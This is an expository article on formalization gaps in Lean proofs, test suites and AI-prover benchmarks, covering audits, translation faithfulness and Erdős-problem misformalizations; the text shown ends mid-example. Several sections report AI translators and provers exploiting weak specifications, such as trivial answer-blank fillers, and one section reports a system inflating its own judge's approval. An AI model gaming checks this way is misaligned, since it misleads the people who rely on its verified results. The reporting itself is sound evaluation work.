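# Formalization gaps in machine-checked proofs and test-verified code

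## What a proof checker and a test suite confirm

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. A *test suite* is a collection of small programs that run a piece of software on chosen inputs and compare the results with what its authors expect. Mathematicians and programmers use these tools to catch errors that human readers miss. Each tool reports acceptance or failure, but the result applies only to what somebody wrote down. A *formalization gap* is a difference between what the tool confirmed and what people meant or believed it had confirmed.

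In mathematics, machine checking starts from an intended claim, usually a sentence in ordinary language. Someone translates it into a *formal statement*, the theorem written in the proof assistant's language. Someone then writes a proof of the formal statement, and the proof assistant accepts or rejects it. Similarly, in software, a programmer expresses the intended behavior as a *specification* (a precise description of what the program must do) or as tests, writes the program and runs the check.

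A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. A test suite checks a program against its tests, and only on the inputs they contain. Neither checks whether the formal statement or the tests express what people intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes this chain from intention to proof for the collections of formal problems used to score AI provers, and places mathematical certainty only in the proof check. Errors can also enter earlier, when the problem in ordinary language is false or ambiguous, and later, when people turn verdicts into a reported score. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the claim it stands for, and a *misformalization* if it does not.

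### How Lean checks a proof

Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant choose Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 at Microsoft. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. A new proof can cite any of them, as a paper cites a known result.

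A theorem in Lean consists of a name, a statement and, after the sign `:=`, a proof:

```lean
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
theorem five : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
```

The proof `rfl` works because both sides of the equation compute to the same number. For harder theorems, the author writes *tactics*, commands such as "argue by induction on n" or "simplify", from which Lean assembles a complete proof with every step explicit. Lean then passes this proof to its *kernel*, a small trusted component described in Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which checks each step against the rules of the logic. Because the kernel rejects any invalid proof, nobody has to trust the tactics, or the person or AI system that wrote the proof. The *trusted base* is everything that must be free of error for the kernel's verdict to be reliable. It consists of the kernel itself (which has had bugs), the axioms, and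 the definitions that give the statement its meaning.

The second theorem is false, but Lean accepts it with only a warning. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, which lets authors sketch a long argument and fill in the pieces later. Lean fills the gap with a special axiom, `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. If a later theorem cites `five` and its own proof has no gap, Lean's editor still puts a double blue check mark beside it. The command `#print axioms` reveals the problem by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems.

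For an ordinary mathematical proof, that list should contain at most three axioms, all stated formally in Lean's chapter on axioms. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type known to have one. `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes the classes of two related objects equal when related objects are grouped into classes. Mathematicians routinely accept all three, so a proof that uses no others relies only on standard assumptions. Any other name in the list needs an explanation.

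*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, recommends its strongest check, a tool named Comparator, for any proof whose author may be trying to mislead. It includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. Someone first writes a trusted file containing the theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly, including every definition it uses, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. In its strictest mode, several independently written kernels must all accept the proof. Even then, the section lists human error in the trusted file among the remaining risks, so a reader still has to judge whether the statement is the right one.

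### A sorting program that passes

The same limit shows up in a few lines of code. Suppose a programmer writes a function to sort a list of numbers. She states the obvious requirement, that the output must be in increasing order, and tests the function on three lists.

```python
def bad_sort(xs):
    return []

def in_order(ys):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))

for xs in [[3, 1, 2], [5, 5, 0], []]:
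    assert in_order(bad_sort(xs))
```

The function `bad_sort` ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so all three tests pass, as would any more tests of the same kind. The fault is in `in_order`, which serves here as the *test oracle*, the part of a test that decides whether an output is right.

A proof in place of the tests changes nothing:

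```lean
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem states that for every list `xs`, each number in `badSort xs` is no larger than any number after it. The proof uses `List.Pairwise.nil`, the library fact that the empty list has this property, because `badSort` always returns the empty list. The proof is correct and covers infinitely many inputs, but the program is useless even though it meets its specification.

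The specification is missing a second condition, that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. In Python the programmer can add `assert Counter(bad_sort(xs)) == Counter(xs)`, which compares how often each element occurs. The first list, `[3, 1, 2]`, now fails because the output is empty. In Lean she can add the requirement `(badSort xs).Perm xs`, that the output be a rearrangement of the input. No proof of this requirement exists for this program, because it is false for `[3, 1, 2]`, and Lean will accept a proof of its negation.

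The wording of the repair also matters. If she had required only that the input and output contain the same values, regardless of how many times each appears, a function that drops duplicates and turns `[2, 2, 1]` into `[1, 2]` would meet the requirement.

A test suite can also miss errors because it covers too few inputs. If the suite contained only the empty list, `bad_sort` would pass even with the corrected oracle, because the empty list is the right output for that input. A proof about all lists covers every input, but its specification can still be too weak, just as a test oracle can.

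### Three versions of one theorem

The same problem arises in mathematics, where it is harder to notice. By the extreme value theorem, a standard result of analysis, every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of this statement. In each, f is a continuous real function on a set K of real numbers.

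| Version | Conditions on K | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | compact, not empty | some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | true |
| Nonemptiness left out | compact | some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | false when K is empty |
| Quantifiers swapped | compact, not empty | for every y in K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) | trivially true |

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. The version without the nonemptiness condition is false because the empty set is compact and contains no point at which a maximum could occur. That version is also the most literal translation, since the sentence in ordinary language does not mention the empty set. Mathematicians exclude the empty set without noticing, so a translator who adds nothing to the sentence gets a false statement.

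The version with swapped quantifiers looks almost the same as the faithful one, but it is trivially true. The point x may now depend on y, so for any y one can take x = y, without using continuity or compactness. For example, the function f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 has no maximum, since one can always move closer to 1, but it satisfies the swapped conclusion. Mohammad and Sheikh regard this as the failure most likely to occur in practice, because the statement remains provable. The proof checker accepts a proof of it just as it would accept a proof of the real theorem.

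### Subtraction and division in Lean

Some misformalizations come from conventions that a reader cannot see in the formal statement. In Lean, every function must return a value of its declared type for every input. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so 2 − 3 needs some natural number as its value, and Lean's designers chose 0. The chapter *Natural Numbers* in the Lean Language Reference includes the examples 8 − 20 = 0 and 5 / 0 = 0. In Mathlib, dividing a real number by zero also gives 0, as does taking the square root of a negative number or the logarithm of zero.

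Giving division by zero a value creates no contradiction, because the theorems that would fail at zero, such as (a / b) · b = a, require b to be nonzero. Alternatives also have drawbacks. One alternative is a logic with a third truth value, "undefined". The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2021) objects in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* that it would force mathematicians to abandon classical logic for little benefit.

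Still, the conventions can change what a statement means. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The problem is to show that M is a proper subset of N. This is true, because putting b = a + 2 into the second formula gives a² + 1, so N contains all of M, and b = 2 gives 1, which is not in M. Every symbol in the Lean version looks right, but it uses natural numbers throughout. For b = 1, 2 and 3 the difference b² − 4b is negative, so Lean replaces it with 0 and the formula gives 5. In Lean, N therefore consists of 5, 10, 17 and so on, while M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. N is now a proper subset of M, so the theorem as written is false.

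The conventions can also make a false claim provable. No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 in ordinary mathematics, but x = 0 does in Lean, so proving that a solution exists takes one line.

### False passes and false rejections

A *false pass* occurs when a check accepts incorrect work, and a *false rejection* occurs when it rejects correct work. The empty-list program that passes the ordering tests is a false pass, and so is a proof of the swapped extreme value theorem if someone mistakes it for a proof of the real one. A *vacuous statement* also produces false passes. Its conditions can never all hold, so it is true regardless of its conclusion, like a theorem about every natural number smaller than zero.

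The FormalMath problem produces false rejections. Its formal statement is false, so Lean cannot accept even a perfect solution to the original problem. Tests also reject correct work when they require more than the task does. For example, if a program must sort a list of people by age and two of them are forty, those two can appear in either order, but a test that compares the output with one fixed list will fail correct programs that use the other order. In the benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited, false rejections lowered the scores of AI provers and false acceptances raised them.

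A false rejection at least leaves someone stuck. A person who can't prove a statement that ought to be true may eventually suspect the statement and look for a counterexample, which often settles the matter, as when someone tries the empty set. But a failed attempt can also look like a hard problem. After a false pass, nobody has a reason to look again. The swapped theorem is true and its proof is valid, so rerunning the kernel won't reveal the error, and someone has to compare the statement with the claim it was meant to express.

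### How much of this work AI now does

AI systems increasingly write the code and proofs that these tools check. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code, which human developers then review. The share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Most companies have a lower share. In early 2026, DX asked developers at more than 500 organisations to estimate the share in their own work, and the average was about 30%, according to its *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*.

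Volume is the better measure for formal proofs. Hales reports that Anthropic's autoformalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean. *Autoformalization* is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, so this one AI project accounts for about 84% of the two combined. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines.

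Line counts somewhat overstate what AI has accomplished, because its proofs are long-winded. *Lean Census* (2026), a statistical comparison of Lean libraries, found 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem in AI-generated libraries, against 0.21 to 0.64 in human-written ones. The company Math Inc. used AI to formalize the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions, and pruning then cut the code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. If the Fermat proof shrank in the same proportion, it would still be twice the size of Mathlib.

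Nobody will read 13 million lines of proof, and nobody needs to, because the kernel checks them. The formal statement still has to be checked for faithfulness to the intended theorem, and the effort depends on the length of the statement and of the definitions beneath it. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, but much of modern mathematics rests on many layers of definitions. AI systems now write the definitions too, in libraries of millions of lines that, according to *Lean Census*, receive little human review. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, explains that AI-generated Lean code needs certain tests before a reader can rely on it, and that nobody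 had yet run them systematically on these papers. It remains an open question who or what will notice when a formal statement misstates the theorem.

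## Wrong statements in Lean benchmarks and in AI translations

Researchers score AI provers on benchmarks, which are lists of Lean statements without proofs. A prover tries to prove each statement, the kernel checks the attempts, and the score is the share of statements proved. In a 2026 audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five widely used benchmarks. miniF2F has 488 problems in the style of school olympiads, ProofNet has 371 undergraduate textbook exercises, and FormalMath has 5,560 problems between those levels. CombiBench has 100 combinatorics problems, and ProverBench has 325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials.

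Other groups have corrected and re-released several of these lists, so the audit covered 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in all. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings. In 398 cases the defect has a machine-checkable certificate, such as values for which the statement is false.

### How the checkers find defects

The checkers are small programs that run inside Lean and inspect each statement after Lean reads it. The counterexample checker substitutes concrete values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and looks for a case where all the conditions hold but the conclusion fails. The vacuity checker tries to derive a contradiction from the conditions alone. If it succeeds, as it would for a theorem that assumes both x < 0 and x > 0, the theorem is vacuous. Another checker flags any use of the keyword `axiom` in a problem file, because a prover can cite an axiom without proving it.

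About 70% of the findings concern arithmetic, where Lean's conventions for subtraction and division can change what a formula means. For a quotient a / b, the checker has Lean's automatic tactics try to prove b ≠ 0 from the theorem's other conditions. If the theorem assumes b > 0, the tactics succeed and the checker reports nothing. If they fail, it reports an unguarded division. For a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, the tactics try to prove b ≤ a, and for a square root, they try to prove that the number under the root is not negative.

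Many such findings are false alarms, because the tactics prove only about 60% of the guards present. For example, they miss conditions inside definitions. The auditors therefore had a language model read the surrounding code, which reduced the arithmetic findings on ProverBench from 427 to 277.

Dividing 4,833 by 10,000 therefore does not give an error rate. The total also counts some statements more than once, because one statement can set off several checkers. The same corrected version of miniF2F also appears in the audit twice, with 74 findings each time, because two groups distribute it with different splits into training and test problems. The certified defects are concentrated in ProverBench, which accounts for 208 of the 398, and the checker for axioms flagged 199 places in that benchmark alone. In FormalMath the audit certified 141 defects, which is about 2.5% of the problems if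 each defect belongs to a different one. The true share of wrong statements there is probably higher, because no checker of this kind can detect that a translator dropped half of the question.

### A missing condition and an impossible one

One of the audit's examples is the ProofNet version of an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook. Let T be a linear map from a finite-dimensional vector space V to a space W, and let null T be the set of vectors that T sends to zero. The exercise is to show that V has a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with null T and on which T takes all its values. For example, if T sends each point (x, y) of the plane to x, then null T is the vertical axis, and U can be the horizontal axis.

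The Lean version doesn't require V to be finite-dimensional, and the result holds without that hypothesis. By the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard axioms include, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimensions. If U is a complement of null T, then every vector v is a sum u + k with u in U and k in null T, so T(v) = T(u), and T takes all its values on U. Ammanamanchi and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they list finite-dimensionality as a missing hypothesis that the result needs. The Lean statement is a true generalization, so a proof of it also proves the textbook exercise.

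Leaving out a condition makes a theorem stronger, and sometimes the stronger theorem is false. One CombiBench problem is to prove that the midpoints of all pairs of 997 points in the plane include at least 1,991 different points. Its first Lean version was false because it did not require the 997 points to be distinct, and if they all coincide, there is only one midpoint. Leaving out part of the conclusion makes a theorem weaker. A 1983 olympiad problem is to prove an inequality and determine when equality holds, but one miniF2F version contains only the inequality, so a prover gets credit for solving half of the problem.

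The audit's clearest vacuous statement also comes from an earlier version of CombiBench. An infinite word in the letters a and b has period N if shifting it by N places leaves it unchanged. The problem starts with a word whose smallest period N is larger than 2ⁿ. It asks for a proof that at least n finite words U are "ubiquitous", which means that Ua, Ub, aU and bU all occur in the infinite word. The Lean version expressed "smallest" with this condition:

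```lean
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The condition is "no number N' below N is a period of W". In Lean the natural number N' can be 0, and every word has period 0, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. N is larger than 2ⁿ, so 0 is below N and no word meets the condition. A prover can therefore derive a contradiction in a few lines, and from it any conclusion, without using the definition of a ubiquitous word. The correct condition covers only N' with 0 < N' < N.

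In a similar case from FormalMath, the problem assumes that, for every positive n, the sum of a sequence's terms a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The Lean version also assumes this for n = 0. Mathlib assigns no divisors to 0, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1.

### How defects lower and raise scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with certified defects, corrected the statements by hand and ran two provers from 2025 on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable and so had been lowering the scores. After the correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the 20 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. They also compared ProofNet with ProofNet#, a version that people had corrected by hand. Many of the original ProofNet statements were too weak, and the repairs lowered the pass rates.

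In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all 488 miniF2F problems by hand and found that the formal and informal statements disagreed in more than half. Sixteen formal statements were unprovable, for reasons such as a missing bracket or a wrong Mathlib function. Many others were much easier than the competition problems. In one olympiad problem, a function is defined by three rules and the task is to find f(4, 1981), but the Lean version required only a formula for f(4, y + 1) in terms of f(4, y).

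They corrected more than 300 Lean statements and released two new versions. One keeps the answer in the statement, as in the original benchmark, and the other requires the prover to find the answer, as a contestant would. The table shows what happened to the 244 test problems in the version that keeps the answers, for the weakest and the strongest of the five provers they tested.

| Test problems in miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, before → after repair | Goedel-V2, before → after repair |
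|---|---|---|
| 13 unprovable | 0 → 4 | 0 → 8 |
| 40 simplified | 29 → 23 | 37 → 33 |
| 45 excessively simplified | 21 → 10 | 42 → 36 |
| All 244 | 50.0% → 41.0% | 82.0% → 74.2% |

On balance, the defects had inflated both provers' results. They had also hidden part of the difference between the provers, since the weaker one lost half of its successes on the most simplified problems and the stronger one lost a seventh.

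### Measuring a translator and a prover together

Testing provers on formal statements skips the first step of an olympiad, where contestants get the problem in ordinary language. Ospanov and colleagues therefore joined a translation model to a proving model and gave credit only if the final theorem matched the original problem. The published accuracy was 97% for the best translator and 70.8% for one of the best provers. If translation and proving succeeded independently, the pair should solve about 69% of the problems, but it solved only 34.8%.

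The best pair did better, solving 49.2% of the test problems (the paper's abstract gives lower figures for the best pipeline, 36% and 40%). Without the requirement that the theorem match the original problem, the same pair scored 77.5%. So in 28 of every 100 problems, the kernel accepted a proof of something much easier than the competition problem. With the corrected benchmark, the two scores were 69.7% and 74.2%, so most of the discrepancy came from the benchmark's own texts. When the pair also had to find the answers, it solved 61.5%. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones do better, but the same measurement can be repeated with any pair.

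### How a benchmark drifts

A benchmark can also change after its release. Mathlib changes daily, and new versions of Lean appear every few months. A file written for one version may stop compiling under the next, and whoever repairs it has to decide again how to express the problem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues illustrate this with an exercise from Walter Rudin's analysis textbook. A set is *perfect* if it is closed and each of its points is a limit of other points of the set. The closed interval from 0 to 1 is perfect, and a nonempty finite set is not. The exercise asks for a proof that any closed subset of a separable metric space is the union of two sets, one perfect and the other finite or countable. Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet came out, so the ProofNet statement includes its own, a closed set that equals the set of its cluster points. ProofNet# uses the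 predicate `Perfect`, which was added to Mathlib in the meantime.

The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but a prover working on the older statement must prove this in Lean before it can apply any of Mathlib's theorems about `Perfect`. With the newer statement it can apply them immediately, and one of them, the Cantor–Bendixson theorem, is nearly the exercise itself. A score on the newer statement therefore measures something different from a score on the older one.

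Copies of a benchmark come to differ in the same way. At least five groups have published versions of miniF2F, and papers often do not record which one they used. One group's port had 13 certified defects in November 2023 and has 6 in its current form. Some problems differ mathematically between versions. For the second problem of the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad, one version assumes √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2 and concludes that x is below 1 − √31/8, about 0.30. Another assumes that the square root of that difference is above 1/2 and concludes that x is below 1 − √127/32, about 0.65. Both theorems are true, and a table of results would list them under the same name.

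Repaired versions need auditing too. The audit certified eight defects, three of them counterexamples, in each of the two versions that Ospanov and colleagues released. They supply a Lean proof for every problem, but a statement with a valid proof has no counterexample, so the statements in the proofs may differ slightly from those in the audited files.

Some of these errors are easy to prevent. When a translator mistypes the name of a variable, Lean can by default treat the misspelled name as a new variable, so the file compiles with a different meaning. Adding the line `set_option autoImplicit false` makes Lean report an error instead. The auditors also recommend that benchmarks state open problems with the keyword `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`, so that a prover cannot cite them as proved.

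### How often AI translations are unfaithful

AI systems wrote many of the statements in these benchmarks, and they now write most new ones. A translator's output first has to *compile*, meaning Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when FormalMath's developers checked the meaning of the compiled statements in 2025, they rejected 60.7% of them. The 141 certified defects in FormalMath are therefore in statements that passed this check.

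Later studies give very different rates, depending on the mathematics and on who judges the translations. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis departed from the source. Lee and colleagues tested six systems on all 1,966 exercises of *Abstract Algebra*, a graduate textbook by David Dummit and Richard Foote. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which reads Lean's error messages and tries again, produced code that compiled for 95.5% of the exercises. A language model rated 51.2% of Codex's output faithful, 38.4% partly faithful, and the rest wrong or vacuous. Some systems had defined the central concept of an exercise as `True`, so every object has the property and the theorem is vacuous.

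*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can write both the formal statement and its proof for 178 problems from postgraduate courses and research. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Lean search tools, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% of its answers also stated the right theorem. Without the search tools, 20.2% compiled and 2.8% also stated the right theorem. The tools tripled the number of answers that compiled, but the share of those answers with the right statement rose only from about 14% to 18%.

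On ProofNet, the same researchers found that the share of translations that compiled and the share that were correct differed by an average of only 2.1 percentage points across 16 models. They excluded the 31% of ProofNet problems whose reference statements were known to be faulty. ProofNet's exercises are short, usually have a single conclusion and need no new definitions. ShadowBench's reference solutions contain an average of 4.5 additional definitions and lemmas per problem, and a mistake in any definition changes the theorem that uses it. Translations of research mathematics are likely to resemble ShadowBench more than ProofNet.

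### Judging faithfulness without a person

Reading every translation takes expert time, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. In one, called *back-translation*, a language model turns the Lean statement into English without seeing the original, and another model compares the two English texts. The 97% mentioned above for Herald, a translation model, came from this method. Ospanov and colleagues reran it on the miniF2F test problems and got 97.5%, while Lean experts who read the translations accepted 62.7%. The automatic judge often ignored small differences that changed the theorem. Part of the gap probably arises because the system could make 128 attempts at each problem, while the experts read only the first one that compiled. When each system had a single attempt, the judge was too strict, accepting 58.6% of the translations by another model, Kimina, while the experts accepted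 88.1%.

Another method compares the translation with a trusted reference statement by trying to prove in Lean that each implies the other. But any two theorems imply each other, because one can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion from scratch. In this sense Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful translation as one that is provably equivalent to what mathematicians would accept. Under this definition, their own swapped version of the extreme value theorem is faithful, because both versions are theorems. An equivalence check is informative only if it is limited to short, simple proofs, but then it rejects many correct translations whose wording differs from the reference.

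Han and colleagues split the reference theorem into simpler consequences, which they call shadows. For example, if the theorem states that a condition A implies both B₁ and B₂, its shadows are "A implies B₁" and "A implies B₂". A translation passes if it implies each shadow and the shadows together imply the translation. A translation that omits B₂ fails because it doesn't imply the second shadow, while one that adds an unwanted conclusion implies both shadows but fails because they don't imply it. Experts and a language model write the checks once for each problem, in about ten minutes, and Lean can then apply them to any number of translations.

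Two mathematicians also judged the compiled answers of six system configurations, so the methods could be compared. In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted translations that the experts considered faithful, and *recall* is the share of faithful translations that the method accepted. The ProofNet figures are for translations by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | ShadowBench: precision | ShadowBench: recall | ProofNet: precision | ProofNet: recall |
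|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the code | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Proved equivalence with a reference | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Vote of three language models | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Shadows | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The language models are useful judges on the short ProofNet exercises. On ShadowBench, however, they accepted fewer than one in ten of the faithful translations, and three quarters of the translations they accepted were unfaithful. Their verdicts agreed with the experts' in 78.5% of cases, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed in 82.2%, since only 17.8% of the translations were faithful. The proofs of equivalence did poorly partly because they compared only the final theorems, not the definitions those theorems depend on.

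The shadows need a correct reference statement, which someone has to write and read. Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem after finding an error in its reference. A theorem that nobody has formalized before has no reference, and a language model is often the only automatic judge available. It can still serve as a first screen. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 problems with known defects, it found 87% of them, but 70% of its alarms were false. It was much better at detecting a missing condition than a change in the logic of a statement.

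### What happens when the translator answers to the judge

*SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) puts a language-model judge inside the translation system. The judge compares the Lean draft with the original, lists whatever is missing, wrong or added, and sends the draft back until Lean accepts the code and the judge approves the meaning. On 45 drafts the researchers chose for their hidden flaws, the judge agreed with three human annotators 71.1% of the time. On two larger public collections, its accuracy was 85.7% and 88.8%.

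Their experiments also show that a judge's approval can overstate improvement when a system receives that judge's criticism. On 300 competition problems with solutions attached, a version of the system that received only Lean's error messages satisfied its own judge in 74.7% of cases and an outside judge, a different language model, in 75.0%. When the system also received its own judge's criticism, that judge's approval rate rose 19 points to 93.7%, while the outside judge's rose about two points to 77.3%.

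Competition problems are also hard to translate because most are questions, while a Lean theorem must be a statement. A translator who knows the answer can turn "Find n such that 4ⁿ = 64²" into the theorem that n = 6. Without the solutions, a single-step translation system put a guessed answer into 70.9% of its theorems, and 80.6% of its rejected drafts were false. The full system guessed in only 2.7% of cases. It instead wrote that exactly one such n exists, which leaves the prover to find it. The outside judge preferred statements with explicit numbers. On the first attempt, the single-step system scored 55.3% with this judge and the full system scored 50.3%. This preference explains 76.8% of the judge's rejections of the full system's drafts.

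Leaving the answer open also creates a loophole. One exercise in LEAN-GAP asks for the order of each element of the integers modulo 12, meaning the smallest positive number of copies of the element that add up to zero. If the statement has a blank for the answer, a prover can fill it with "the order of this element" and finish in one line. Lee and colleagues wrote a script that rejects such answers before Lean checks the proof.

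### Human readers and their own mistakes

For the released dataset, Lee and colleagues check each statement by hand instead of relying on their automatic judge. One person prepares the statement, and a second compares it with the textbook. This was the slowest part of the project, and they have finished 430 of the 1,966 exercises. They also used language models as an additional check. In one case, a person had formalized the rule that the inverse of a product a₁a₂⋯aₙ in a group is the product of the inverses in reverse order. The Lean version left the order unchanged, which is false in general, and the error was found using Claude Opus 4.7.

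Sometimes the textbook is at fault. Another exercise asks for a proof that, for an odd prime p and a positive integer n, (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² does not leave remainder 1 on division by pⁿ. For n = 1 the exponent is not a whole number, so n was evidently meant to be at least 2. Lean replaces 1 − 2 with 0, so the exponent becomes 1, and for p = 3 the number 4 does leave remainder 1 on division by 3. Aristotle, an AI prover, found this counterexample, and the statement now requires n ≥ 2. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a test of AI translation on 227 statements from four university textbooks, marks 18 that are false as printed or that lost some of their context when the researchers extracted them. A word-for-word translation of a statement that is false as printed is also false, so someone has to decide what the author meant.

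## Erdős problems and the Formal Conjectures library

Textbook exercises and competition problems have known solutions, so a reader can compare the formal statement with a proof on paper, which isn't possible for an open conjecture. Google DeepMind keeps a public library of Lean statements that includes many open conjectures, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes its contents as of November 2026. Of its 7,559 statements, 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are problems that mathematicians have already solved. The other 2,994 are supporting statements, mostly small checks on the library's own definitions. Anyone can replace a conjecture's `sorry` with a proof and check it with Lean's kernel.

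Almost half of the statements come from erdosproblems.com, a list of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom started it in early 2023 for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Erdős asked hundreds of questions over some sixty years, in papers, surveys and talks, and he sometimes worded the same question differently.

Open conjectures are the easiest statements to get wrong because no proof has tested them. A Lean proof has to use the theorem's definitions and conditions, so a missing condition usually breaks the proof at the step that needs it, and contradictory conditions make the proof suspiciously short. Someone formalizing an open conjecture writes `sorry` in place of the proof and gets none of this feedback. Even among the library's solved research problems, only 42% have a known formal proof.

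### Three levels of misformalization

DeepMind's researchers sort misformalizations by how much the person who wrote the Lean version is at fault. At the *translation* level, the original text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean statement means something different. At the *underspecified* level, the text is accurate for specialists but leaves out a detail. At the *source* level, the text does not express what its author meant.

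One translation error concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 1. The library defined the property like this:

```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number, so x² + 3x + 1 has coefficient 0 for x³, x⁴ and all higher powers. Because 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the original definition, which required every coefficient to be odd. Any theorem with that hypothesis was therefore vacuously true. The repaired definition covers only coefficients up to the degree.

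One question on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems was underspecified. The problem is whether, for any two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members, some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite. The Lean version covered every N from 1 upward, but for N = 1 both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green meant large N, as number theorists would assume, and the repaired statement covers only sufficiently large N.

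The error in Erdős problem 918 was already in its source. The *chromatic number* of a graph is the smallest number of colors needed to give any two vertices joined by an edge different colors, and ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes. The question is whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. Erdős and András Hajnal included "at most" in 1968, but Erdős left it out in 1969, and the website followed the 1969 wording. Without "at most", every such subgraph must have chromatic number exactly ℵ₀, and the answer is trivially no, because you can pick ℵ₁ vertices and delete every edge between them to get a subgraph that needs only one color. Erdős and Hajnal had meant subgraphs that keep all the edges between their vertices, but AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover, found a trivial solution for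 those as well.

By November 2026, contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations.

| Level | Type of error | Fixed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misreading Lean's syntax, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 | 3.1% |
| Translation | Misunderstanding a Lean type or operation | 103 | 35.4% |
| Translation | Misstating the text, such as a wrong quantifier or a dropped condition | 140 | 48.1% |
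| Underspecified | Convention left out of the text | 23 | 7.9% |
| Source | Wording that changed as authors repeated it | 15 | 5.2% |
| Source | Mathematical error in the text | 1 | 0.3% |

About 87% of the fixed cases are translation errors. The table probably understates the share of source errors, because they are harder to find. A Lean expert can find a translation error by comparing two texts, but finding a source error takes knowledge of the subject and sometimes of a paper from the 1960s.

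### Problem 124: two versions of one question

At the end of November 2025, mathematicians learned that Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem starts with a list of distinct integers d ≥ 3, called bases, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer can be written by adding together one sum of distinct powers of each base. With these bases, for example, 23 = (9 + 1) + (4 + 1) + (7 + 1).

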